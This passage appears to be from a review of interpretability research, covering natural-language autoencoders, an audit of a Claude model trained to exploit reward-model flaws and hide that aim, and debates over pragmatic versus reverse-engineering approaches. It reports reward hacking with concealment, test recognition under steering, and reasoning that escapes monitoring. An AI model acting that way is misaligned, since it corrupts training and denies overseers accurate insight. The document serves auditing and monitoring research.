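NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model is processing. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a source that did not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recur at several tokens are more likely to be true. But researchers can check these patterns only for claims about the text, and they may not hold for claims about the model's internal reasoning. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

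The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it may infer more than the activation contains. Suppose the activation in the blackmail test represented only an affair, a threat of replacement and an opportunity for blackmail. A verbaliser familiar with safety tests might add that the scenario looks artificial, even if Opus 4.6 had not drawn that conclusion. The first stage of training could encourage such guesses, because Opus 4.5 was prompted to write the summaries by imagining what a language model would be thinking about at that point.

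A description can also leave out what matters. An FVE of 0.7 means the reconstruction misses 30% of the variance, and a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the output. Even a true description of an activation doesn't show that later layers use the information, just as an accurate probe doesn't.

An experiment with a planted aim shows how much this matters when someone wants to rule out a hidden aim. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Anthropic's *Auditing hidden objectives* describes an earlier exercise in which four teams had access to some of the model's training data while investigating it. In the new experiment, AI agents using NLAs could discover the aim without any training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs trained on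 the same generic text as the NLAs did not reliably help.

However, only the NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models. One trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the resulting habits but not the aim that connected them. The researchers knew from earlier work which layer to use, but someone auditing an ordinary model would not. Finding a hidden aim with an NLA can therefore be good evidence that it exists, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

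The verbaliser also takes a lot of compute. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so using it on every token of a transcript is impractical when the transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes take much less compute and are better suited to monitoring all of a model's traffic.

### Three views of what to prioritise

How much description researchers want depends largely on which uses they consider most urgent and what they think is achievable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with proxy tasks, which have objective results that should track the real goal. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) used the Sonnet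 4.5 experiment as an example of a simple method that proved more useful than complicated ones.

Nanda and colleagues cite rapid progress in AI and the field's own successes and failures as reasons for their new approach, but they consider their strongest argument to be that it seems to have an impact. They count their research on SAEs, which took up much of 2024, among their past mistakes. They improved how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations but learned little about whether this made SAEs useful. They learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. For example, they had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on new kinds of data, which mostly turned out to be false. They argue that partial understanding has produced the useful results so far, though they do not think others should abandon reverse engineering.

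Some readers object that important discoveries often come from curiosity and rarely from a plan for their use. A more serious problem is that a proxy can stop tracking the real goal without anyone noticing. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review of the post, criticises it for not explaining how researchers would detect this. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, for example, a higher rate of misconduct under steering looks like progress whether the steering removed the model's ability to recognise tests or damaged the model. Anthropic had a similar problem in training, where some interventions reduced misconduct on the targeted tests but not in separate audits. Such audits partly solve the problem, as long as developers don't optimise for them too.

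Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. It now concentrates on monitoring misalignment that models do not express and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that recent incidents need to be investigated, which often depends on knowing what a model was thinking when it acted.

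*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that NLAs provide neither understanding nor dependable monitoring, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the verbaliser may describe thoughts that the model did not have. A tool that sometimes gives false descriptions can still be useful for monitoring if its error rate is known. But measuring that rate requires cases in which the right answer is known, and it rarely is for unspoken thoughts. Researchers can get some of these cases from models with planted aims, though such models may differ from those that develop the same aims in ordinary training. The objection matters less for finding causes when a reading only suggests where to look and other evidence confirms it, as with the Russian answers.

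Other researchers still aim for fuller reverse engineering. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work in the field. One of the most optimistic is Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. Many researchers believe that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neurons because they have too few neurons, a theory called superposition. They conclude that people have to untangle the concepts with tools such as SAEs. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the classic evidence for this view was misread.

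In Cammarata's account, most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one concept and expanded to related ones. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", and the link between the first and last is clear only to someone who knows the intermediate step. In an older image model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were interpretable, but ordinary improvements to the architecture made at least 99% of them easy to interpret. A preliminary study of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. If networks are this interpretable, researchers can study their neurons and connections directly, with AI agents doing many of the experiments.

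Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. More importantly, describing each neuron doesn't explain what the network computes with them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found strong interactions between components even in small models, and a hidden aim could depend on a combination of neurons that each look harmless. In a network with a million neurons, an unexplained 2% would also be 20,000 neurons. That may not matter to someone who wants to understand a particular behaviour, but it matters to someone trying to rule out a hidden aim, which could depend on those neurons.
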